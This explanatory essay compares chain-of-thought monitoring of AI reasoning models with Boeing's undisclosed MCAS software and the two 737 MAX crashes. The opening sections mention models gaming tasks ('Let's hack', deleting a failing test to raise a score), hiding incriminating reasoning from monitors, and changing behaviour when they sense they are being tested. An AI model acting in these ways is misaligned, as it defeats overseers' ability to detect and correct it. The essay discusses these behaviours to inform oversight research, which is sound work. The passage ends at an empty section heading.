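# Readable AI reasoning compared with the undisclosed MCAS flight control software as an aid to oversight

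## What overseers can see of an automated system

Many current AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer a question or take an action. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second AI model reads this reasoning for signs of trouble. Advocates believe it shows overseers things they could not learn by watching the model's behaviour. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had no such information about MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and most of them did not know it existed. Comparing the two cases is one way to judge how much readable reasoning helps oversight.

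### The 737 MAX crashes

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software in the 737 MAX's flight control computer. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, taken from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On 29 October 2018, false readings from one of these sensors set off MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor set it off four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which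 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and had not told the vast majority of MAX pilots about it.

### Reasoning models and their monitors

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token becomes part of the input for computing the next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of steps before it answers or acts. The text of those steps is called its chain of thought.

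Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever led to a high score more likely. In the simplest version, only the final result is scored. Training still shapes the chain of thought, because steps that tend to lead to good results also become more likely. But the chain of thought is not scored directly, and much of the case for monitoring rests on this. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several rival laboratories, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's answers are a poor place to look for bad intentions, because developers reward answers for looking helpful and harmless. The chain of thought gets no such direct reward, so they argue that it may contain things the model has learned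 to leave out of its answers.

A monitor is a person or, more often, a second AI model that reads a model's reasoning, its actions or both and flags misbehaviour. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task, from what the monitor sees. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Unfaithful reasoning can still help a monitor predict behaviour. For example, a model might write that it will delete a failing software test because the test is out of date, when it is really acting from a habit of raising its score. The stated reason is unfaithful, but anyone who reads it still learns that the model plans to delete the test.

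### Why hard problems push reasoning into text

The architecture of language models gives a reason to expect their reasoning to appear in their text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but not back down. Results from the top layers can reach the bottom layers only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom as new input. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one pass through the stack allows must therefore go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

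Adding a thousand numbers takes many additions but few consecutive steps, because 500 pairs can be added at once, then 250, and so on for ten rounds. Following a thousand instructions may offer no such shortcut if each depends on the result of the last. Transformers do an enormous amount of work in parallel but only a limited amount in series.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates limits on how much serial computation a network can do between readable points. It treats a network as a circuit of simple operations, each on one or two numbers, and defines the network's depth as the longest path from input to output in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The paper excludes enormous circuits because a giant lookup table could otherwise replace any computation. Opaque serial depth is the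 greatest such depth between one readable point and the next. For a transformer with *L* layers, internal vectors of width *D* and a text of *T* tokens, it grows no faster than *L* × (log *T* + log *D*).

The calculated depths are upper bounds, because nobody has a practical way of finding the shallowest circuit. For the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with about a billion parameters, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. That gives 4,490 steps at the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the text adds eight steps. The largest model in the family has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound of 11,662 is only about 2.6 times as high. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from token to token, depth grows as (*L* + *T*) × log *D*, where *L* is the number of layers and *D* is the network's width. Once the text is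 long enough, doubling its length roughly doubles the unwritten serial work.

These figures put a limit on what a model could do unseen, but they do not measure what it does or establish which tasks exceed that limit. Complexity theorists have good reason to think that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, cannot be solved by any shallow circuit, but this rests on unproved conjectures. Korbak and colleagues also concede that whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning is an open question.

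Even when a model must write out its reasoning, a person may not be able to understand the text, because the model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues answer that models have a strong tendency to use words as people do, because in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, they learn to predict mostly human-written text. They call the combined claim the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand that chain of thought. A model with this property could still write down the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its internal computation.

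On easier tasks a model does not need to write out its reasoning, so overseers depend on its tendency to do so anyway. That tendency seems fairly hard to suppress in the models studied so far. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the joint paper, Korbak (2025) offers as evidence that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. The tendency is still less dependable than necessity would be, because further training could remove it without running into any limit of the architecture.

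Recent change in the serial limit depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a point in the computation as readable only if pre-training gave its tokens their meanings, developers have not since widened the range of possible outputs, and nobody has retrained the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. By that standard, depth in models with published weights mostly follows the number of layers and has risen slowly in recent years. The paper also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4. The measure can reveal a change in design, but it deliberately ignores ordinary later training, so a chain of thought that became gibberish would still count as readable.

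How opaque DiffusionGemma appears depends heavily on whether its intermediate steps are classified as readable. An ordinary language model writes one token after another, while a text diffusion model such as DiffusionGemma produces provisional text and refines it over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot read what passes between those steps, and at 1.1 times if they can.

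### Description, display and record

Overseers may have three kinds of information about a machine. A standing description, such as an aircraft manual, explains how the machine works and what it will do under given conditions. A display shows what the machine is doing now. A record lets someone reconstruct what it did.

The pilots of Lion Air 610, the first of the two MCAS crashes, had neither a description of the software nor a display of its activity. They could feel the nose drop and see the trim wheel turn as the stabilizer moved, but no cockpit display showed that MCAS was the cause. The flight data and cockpit voice recorders did keep a record, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) helped Indonesian investigators download and analyse, but by then it could help only other crews.

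A chain of thought works like a display when a monitor reads it during a task, and like a record when an investigator reads the saved text later. It does not describe how the model behaves in general, because it concerns only the run that produced it. The gist of MCAS fits into one sentence: with the autopilot off, if the angle of attack passes a set trigger, the software moves the stabilizer to bring the nose down. Boeing's engineers could have given that sentence to every pilot, and it would have applied to future flights. Nobody can write an equivalent for a reasoning model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. Researchers are trying to read those numbers directly, but Korbak and colleagues judge that reliable tools for overseeing AI agents this way will require further breakthroughs.

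*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, divides AI oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Overseers need a display to monitor a system and a record to investigate an incident. Auditors lack a description of the model, so they put it in trial situations and infer from its behaviour how it will act elsewhere. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the Institute's summary of the same work, this inference is becoming less reliable because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

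### The claimed advantage and four questions

In his talk, Korbak recalled that ten years earlier researchers had expected AI agents to be networks that reasoned in high-dimensional vector spaces, so that people could supervise them only by watching what they did. "But we were lucky," he said, because today's agents reason in natural language before they act. The crews of the 737 MAX had only seconds to work out why the nose was falling, whereas advocates of monitoring argue that an overseer can read a reasoning model's plan before the model carries it out. They add that the model needs this written reasoning for any task hard enough to be dangerous, and that nobody has trained it to make the text presentable. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tasks have written things as blunt as "Let's hack". The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum,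 an industry body, presents monitoring as a fragile opportunity to stop treating advanced AI as an impenetrable black box.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were typically more monitorable than short ones, which is encouraging if the hardest tasks require the most writing. A weak monitor also gained more from extra computing time when it could see the reasoning. An admission in the reasoning is good evidence of trouble, but its absence is poor evidence of safety wherever the model could have done the work without writing out its reasoning.

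Whether overseers have the advantage in a particular case turns on four questions:

1. Was the overseer told?
2. Does what is shown contain what decides the behaviour?
3. Can someone read it and act in time?
4. Does it survive changes to the system?

Access to an AI's reasoning depends on who the overseer is. A developer may read a chain of thought that its customers and regulators never see. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing it to users, because publicity could push developers to train models to write reasoning that looks safe, which might ruin it as evidence.

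An accurate display can still omit what matters. Boeing considered and rejected an MCAS light for the flight deck, but according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the light would have come on only if MCAS failed to activate. MCAS activated repeatedly on both fatal flights, so the light would presumably have stayed off. The similar worry about a chain of thought is that it may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. Korbak acknowledges that it doesn't always, but suggests that it may be faithful enough in the cases that matter, since studies that find otherwise tend to use problems a model can solve without written reasoning.

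In principle, overseers of an AI model have time to intervene. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the basic procedure as reading the model's steps as it writes them and stopping it if they express a concerning intention. A second AI model can read the steps much faster than a person could, but someone must have connected it to a means of stopping the first model before that model acts.

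Even a good description of an automated system can go out of date. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 so that it could activate at lower speeds, and anyone who knew only the earlier version would have been relying on an outdated description. The readability of an AI's reasoning can also be affected by changes in training or design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that opaque recurrence, in which a model's internal state feeds back into it without becoming text, could rapidly make reasoning much harder to monitor. Experts interviewed by the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about whether designs that reason without text will become dominant.

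## MCAS: a flight control function left out of the pilots' manual

### How MCAS worked

Boeing added MCAS to correct handling problems that came with the 737 MAX's new engines. In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it modified the 737 NG. The NG's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, too low to fit larger ones in the same position, so Boeing mounted the new engines farther forward and higher. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this position meant that adding thrust when the nose was already high pitched it up further and could bring the aircraft close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Also, in a high-speed turn that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for certification, pilots pulling back on the MAX's control column felt its resistance slacken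 when it should have changed smoothly. Boeing's engineers considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but found that these did not solve the problem and turned to software.

MCAS alternated between the left and right angle-of-attack sensors from flight to flight. In the original design, it could activate only when the sensor reading was high and the aircraft exceeded a certain G-force, which normal airline flights do not reach. That design also limited MCAS to moving the horizontal stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees.

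Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly when it neared a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could activate at those speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. The system still relied on one sensor at a time.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly. Lowering the nose does not correct a broken sensor, so a false high reading would keep triggering MCAS until the pilots disabled it. To do that, they had to flip two cutout switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. Pulling back on the control column was not enough, because the column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces at the tail that the stabilizer could overpower. Indonesian accident investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after only two activations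 if the pilot did not counteract them.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with stricter limits for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. In its reply to Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing announced similar limits for the MAX.

| | 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX after Boeing's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | One at a time | At least two | Two, which must agree |
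| Stabilizer movement | Repeated | Once per activation | Once in response to a false reading |
| How pilots override it | Cutout switches | Pulling back on the stick | Pulling back on the control column |

Angle-of-attack sensors sit outside the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. CNN found at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing could still let MCAS rely on a single sensor because it had not rated a false activation as dangerous enough to require a backup. It assumed a crew would treat a false activation as runaway stabilizer trim, a known emergency in which the motor suddenly drives the stabilizer towards one end of its range. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise a runaway and complete the procedure to stop it within four seconds. The design's safety therefore depended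 on pilots responding quickly, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed.

### The cost of a new function

Boeing sold the MAX to airlines partly on the promise that 737 NG pilots could fly it without simulator training. The FAA grades the training pilots need for a new variant from Level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing aimed for no more than 16 hours at Level B, which allows lectures or a computer course followed by a test. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Committee's staff that this was a "design objective" of the program. The computer course the FAA eventually approved took about two hours.

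Boeing also had a contract with Southwest Airlines under which an FAA decision to require more training could cost Boeing a large sum. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training or more than ten hours of training of any kind, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond ten hours. AirInsight (2020) quotes a slightly different account from the same congressional investigation, in which Boeing had to discount each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training.

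In May 2013 Teal listed the effect of MCAS on pilot training among the program's open risks. Later that month employees met to discuss what to call the software. They recorded in a company database that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because it meant changes to manuals and training. They proposed looking into dropping the name and covering the function as a revision of speed trim, an older 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. An employee summarised the discussion in an email on 7 June and warned that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They settled on using the name internally and describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed.

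Boeing disputes that this amounted to hiding MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the Committee, Boeing's lawyers pointed out that the team had kept the name, and that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS and called it new. The Committee accepts that Boeing gave regulators information about MCAS, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. It objects to how Boeing described the software and why.

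The Committee's judgments call for some caution, because Democratic staff wrote the report and the Republican members did not endorse it. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, the senior Republican, Sam Graves, said the investigation had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and worked backwards. The main evidence about the 2013 meeting, though, is Boeing's own paperwork, which gives the cost of training and certification as the motive. No senior official attended the meeting, so the paperwork is weaker evidence of what the company's leaders intended.

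Boeing had removed the MCAS indicator light from the design in a similar way. Its engineers included the light in a November 2012 design memo. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, later testified that Boeing dropped it because the existing light for speed trim failures already covered MCAS failures. The light's label and the accompanying explanation would at least have told pilots that the aircraft had something called MCAS. In notes from a 2014 meeting, employees rated an MCAS failure as minor if the crew received a warning and major if the crew did not. They also asked what a crew would do with the warning.

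### Removal from the manual

On the morning of 30 March 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the MAX program's general manager, approved the redesign of MCAS. About three hours later, at 11:16, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. Forkner wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning pilots would not notice it, and that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

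The House Committee could not interview Forkner or establish that he knew about the redesign when he sent the email, although the timing looks damning. Leverkuhn said he had not known about the request, and Teal said he did not recall whether he had. Both thought someone should have told Forkner about the new version. Forkner may therefore have given the FAA a description he believed was accurate, hours after his superiors had made it obsolete. In January 2017 he also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables that list the differences between the NG and the MAX for pilots.

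The Committee says the FAA approved removing any reference to MCAS from the manual. Even if the acronym remained somewhere, such as in a list of abbreviations, it would not have told pilots that the software could move the stabilizer, what triggered it or how to stop it.

At least one airline, Southwest, received a description of MCAS in July 2014, when Forkner and a colleague gave it a 75-page presentation with two slides on the system. According to the slides, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down without pilot input when the angle of attack passed a threshold, operated near a stall, and was off when the autopilot was on. Southwest's pilots did not receive this information, and Boeing later had references to MCAS removed from the documents it gave to airlines. The slides also described the original version, so a pilot who had read them would have known what MCAS did but underestimated how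 far the later version could move the stabilizer and how readily it could activate.

### Boeing's reasons

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House Committee in October 2019 that the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft "rather than try to educate them on the system details". That is a sensible principle for a manual, which pilots have to search quickly. Boeing expected MCAS to act very rarely. It also believed that pilots already had a procedure for a failure, because the cutout switches stop the stabilizer's motor whatever started it, so a crew does not strictly need to know the cause to stop the movement.

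This argument depends on pilots recognising the failure as runaway trim. But a bad angle-of-attack reading that triggers MCAS can also set off a false stall warning and make the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, none of which happens in an ordinary runaway. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all these alerts at once. Boeing's simulator tests covered only the stabilizer's movement.

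In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing still told the FAA that its rationale for leaving MCAS out of the training material "remains valid". That October Hamilton told Congress that Boeing now understood that pilots wanted more information, and that the company would add it to the manuals. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

### What Boeing and the FAA knew

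MCAS was well known inside Boeing. The aviation journalist Christine Negroni said it appeared half a million times in the company's emails and other documents, WHYY reported. Some of these documents concerned faults that contributed to the crashes.

In simulator tests in 2012, one Boeing test pilot recognised and reacted to a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome "catastrophic", the FAA's term for a failure likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. In an email that November, an engineer asked two test pilots whether training and knowledge of the system would make crews respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not. Boeing chose the less severe rating, "hazardous", reasoning that pilots would be trained to recognise a runaway and would work as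 a team.

One slow response in a simulator does not show how often airline pilots would respond too slowly, but Boeing had little evidence that they would respond in time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 multinational examination of the MAX's certification, found no studies supporting the FAA's assumptions about reaction times. It also noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to react than the guidance suggests.

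Boeing recorded the test result of more than ten seconds in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, the last after the MAX had entered service. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents. Boeing told the House Committee it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA, and no rule specifically required Boeing to do so. Leverkuhn and Teal said they had not known about the test. Teal had also approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

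Engineers asked about both of those features before certification. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable if one angle-of-attack sensor failed. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, and the same representative asked colleagues to look into it. When an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, another replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either fatal flight. The sender of another email came closer to the truth, writing that they did not think the repeated activation was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position. Two days later, participants in a meeting concluded that no redesign was needed to deal with false sensor readings. Boeing later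 explained that the experts and pilots involved had expected crews to manage with familiar techniques.

Different parts of the FAA knew different things about MCAS. Boeing says that FAA staff observed the expanded version during certification flights, but the official who approved removing MCAS from the manual did not know it had changed. The multinational review found that disconnected groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognise. Boeing had not updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe the extension to lower speeds. The FAA produced 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The reviewers believed that such a paper would probably have identified that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

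The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, including 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. It at first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated them in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before certifying the aircraft in March. In a review drafted after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee and was preparing a new certification law, objected that the MAX "was compliant and not safe".

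### An alert that did not work

Pilots did have a description of the AOA Disagree alert, which should have revealed a bad sensor. It was supposed to appear on the flight display when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard on every MAX, but it did not work on more than 80 per cent of them.

The fault came from a fix to another part of the display. In November 2014 Boeing told its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, that the alert should work whether or not an airline had bought an optional dial showing the angle of attack. The following May, Boeing reported that the alert could appear when one sensor was providing no valid data, which made the comparison meaningless. To prevent this, Collins changed the software so that the alert would appear only if the dial was on the display. This solved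 the problem but disabled the alert on every aircraft without the dial, which Boeing did not notice when it tested and accepted the change.

Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe, and Boeing put off the repair until a software update planned for 2020. One employee wrote that Boeing should send a bulletin to tell pilots "what they may be missing". Staff prepared a notice to airlines, but Boeing never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 200 aircraft were flying without a working alert. Lion Air's manual, which Boeing had revised in August 2018, still described the alert as if it worked.

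Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, because it did not call for any particular action from the crew. But the FAA said Boeing had to install a working alert, since it was part of the certified design. Muilenburg told Congress, "We made a mistake." The manual's false description was in one respect worse for pilots than no description, because a crew that trusted it had reason to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the two sensors agreed.

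### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, on the Indonesian island of Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement, a refurbished part from a company in Florida, gave readings that were wrong by 21 degrees. The installation test should have caught the error but did not. The photographs the mechanic supplied as evidence of the repair showed a different aircraft.

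MCAS activated on the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. The captain's control column shook throughout, falsely warning of a stall, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The two pilots struggled to control the aircraft. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised that the stabilizer was the problem and told them to cut power to its motor. They did so with the cutout switches, adjusted the stabilizer by hand for most of the flight and landed safely.

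This flight is the best evidence for Boeing's argument, because the crew stopped MCAS with the standard procedure without knowing what it was. But the solution came from a third person who was not flying the aircraft, and an airline cannot count on having one. The NTSB compared this flight with the two fatal ones and found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three.

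The next crew did not learn what had happened. After landing in Jakarta, the captain recorded the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light in the maintenance log, but did not mention the shaking column, the stabilizer's movement or the use of the cutout switches. Someone reading the log would have seen an instrument problem, but would not have learned that the previous crew had nearly lost control or how they had recovered.

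Flight 610 took off the following morning with the same sensor. Its captain had more than 5,100 hours on Boeing 737s and its first officer more than 4,200. The false reading again produced a stall warning and incorrect airspeed and altitude displays. It also set off MCAS once the pilots retracted the flaps, the panels that give the wings extra lift at take-off. The pilots fought MCAS's repeated activations for roughly the last six minutes of the flight, until they could no longer recover.

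The pilots had plenty of information, but little of it pointed to the cause. The shaking column suggested that the aircraft was flying too slowly or with its nose too high, but the airspeed displays they would have used to check this disagreed. The alert that would have identified the sensor stayed off. The stabilizer moved in repeated bursts, which the Indonesian investigators thought a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake for the normal speed trim system, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. One bad reading caused both the false stall warning and the falling nose, but to connect them the pilots would have needed to know that the aircraft had software that lowered the nose in response to a high angle of attack.

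Boeing did not describe MCAS to MAX operators generally until 10 November 2018, 12 days after Lion Air flight 610 crashed. Knowing about MCAS might not have saved the Lion Air crew, since the Ethiopian Airlines crew, who had been told more, also crashed. Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators concluded flight 610 crashed because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the automated system. The investigators also blamed the aircraft's design, inadequate training and poor maintenance. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, writes that they listed nine contributing factors and treated Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors. A correctly calibrated sensor, a working alert or a complete log entry could each have changed what the crew faced.

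### The criminal case

The House Committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment", but acknowledged that it was difficult to know whether the company had deliberately deceived anyone about MCAS or had shown poor judgement. Boeing avoided the question in its reply, a statement reproduced in Business Jet Traveler's *House Report Blasts Boeing, FAA for 737 Max Failures*. It said it had learned hard lessons from the accidents "and from the mistakes we have made", and pointed to changes in its organisation and the testing of the revised aircraft.

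The US Department of Justice pursued a criminal case against Boeing over misleading the FAA, but it ended without a trial of the company. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025), an article on a Spanish technology blog, reported in November 2025 that a judge had dismissed the case at the government's request, despite disagreeing with the decision. According to the headline, Boeing has probably escaped trial for good.

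## Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302: a crew that had been told

Airlines had known about MCAS for four months when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA warned them that one bad angle-of-attack reading could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and told pilots which switches would stop it. The crew of flight 302 used those switches and still lost control. The second crash is therefore better evidence than the first of how much disclosure helps on its own.

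### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots

Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) followed a day later, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). The FAA gave airlines three days to add new instructions to their flight manuals. Under these instructions, if the stabilizer moved without a command and any of nine listed signs appeared, the crew had to carry out the existing runaway stabilizer procedure, set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The signs included a shaking control column, disagreement between the airspeed or altitude displays, increasingly heavy controls and an autopilot that would not engage.

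These instructions linked the false stall warning to the falling nose, a connection the Lion Air pilots were left to make themselves. But the FAA did not name MCAS. It wrote that the MAX used a "Flight Control Computer command of pitch trim" to improve handling, and that a false reading could cause this command to lower the nose for up to 10 seconds at a time.

Ethiopia's accident investigators published their final report, the EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, in December 2022. They pointed out in their analysis, much of which appears in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, that the FAA had left out a basic condition: MCAS operated only when the flaps were fully up. Pilots who knew this could also have stopped MCAS by extending the flaps. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety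 Assessment Process* (September 2019), the Lion Air crew extended their flaps again for almost two minutes after the first two activations. MCAS resumed once they retracted them.

Boeing's bulletin also misleadingly referred to a sensor failure "that occurs during manual flight only". A sensor can fail at any time, but MCAS activates only when the autopilot is off. The EAIB thought the captain might have concluded that engaging the autopilot would stop the problem.

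Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer with electric trim switches on the control wheel, which drive the same motor as MCAS. Once they cut power to that motor, they can move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand, so they need to bring it back electrically before using the cutout switches. This was the advice that mattered most on flight 302. The FAA mentioned it at the end of a note below the procedure, as something pilots "can" do, but pilots had been trained to respond to a runaway stabilizer by cutting the power at once.

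The FAA required airlines to revise a document but not to retrain anyone. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the version of the order printed in the US government's official journal, estimated that compliance would take one hour of work and cost $85 per aircraft.

Ethiopian Airlines recorded the change to its manual on 8 November. It sent the new information to pilots through an electronic system called Logipad. The BEA, the French agency that read out the aircraft's recorders at Ethiopia's request, objected that the airline had relied on this system alone, although it could not establish whether pilots had read or understood what they received.

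The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. He had taken the computer course on the MAX in July 2018 and his latest simulator check on 1 October, both before the Lion Air crash. The first officer was 25, had 361 hours and had qualified on the aircraft in December, after the directive. No one can establish exactly what either pilot knew about MCAS. They used the right switches, but that could be explained by either knowledge of MCAS or their ordinary training for a runaway stabilizer.

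### From the false reading to the crash

The flight recorder stored no signal for MCAS itself. Investigators inferred each activation from the autopilot, the flaps and the way the stabilizer moved.

At 05:38:44 UTC, shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor began to give false readings. It soon showed 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. The captain's control column started to shake, and the displays on his side showed an airspeed and altitude that were too low. Four seconds later, a master caution light and an anti-ice light came on. The BEA calculated that messages warning that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed appeared within a few more seconds. Neither pilot mentioned them, and the BEA concluded that the crew most probably never saw them.

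The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, asking "What's going on?" after the second attempt. The third attempt succeeded, but the false reading had made the calculated minimum safe speed far too high, and the autopilot lowered the nose to reach that speed. The autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds. The pilots had begun retracting the flaps in the meantime, so MCAS could activate as soon as the flaps were fully up.

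MCAS activated at 05:40:00 and in nine seconds moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain was pulling back with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units. MCAS activated again five seconds after he stopped. This time he trimmed for nine seconds, which reversed the second movement but not the first. The first officer twice suggested cutting out the trim, the captain agreed, and power to the trim went off at about 05:40:38.

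The switches worked, and when MCAS issued a third command a few seconds later, the stabilizer did not move. But it was still at 2.3 units, compared with 5.6 at take-off, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. The engines also stayed at take-off thrust, because the false reading had stopped the automatic throttle from reducing it. The aircraft passed its speed limit of 340 knots, which set off another alarm.

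About a minute after the crew cut the power, the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not, then tried the hand wheel and said that was not working either. Correcting the stabilizer's position would have taken about 40 turns of the wheel. Investigators who recreated the conditions in a simulator found even one turn extremely difficult at both 220 and 340 knots.

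At 05:42:54, while checking the master caution light, both pilots read out "left alpha vane", the name of the faulty sensor. The sensor's reading had gone wrong more than four minutes earlier, and the flight had about 50 seconds left. But the alert concerned the sensor's heater, and did not show that the angle reading was false or that it had caused the stabilizer to move.

The captain then said the pitch was not enough and added, "Put them up." The recordings indicate that the crew restored power to the stabilizer motor, which the directive had told them not to do. They tried unsuccessfully to engage the autopilot. The captain gave two short nose-up trim inputs, and at 05:43:21 MCAS activated for the last time, moving the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. The nose fell even though the pilots pulled back as hard as they could. The recordings stopped 23 seconds later, about five minutes after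 the first false reading.

### The investigators' disagreement

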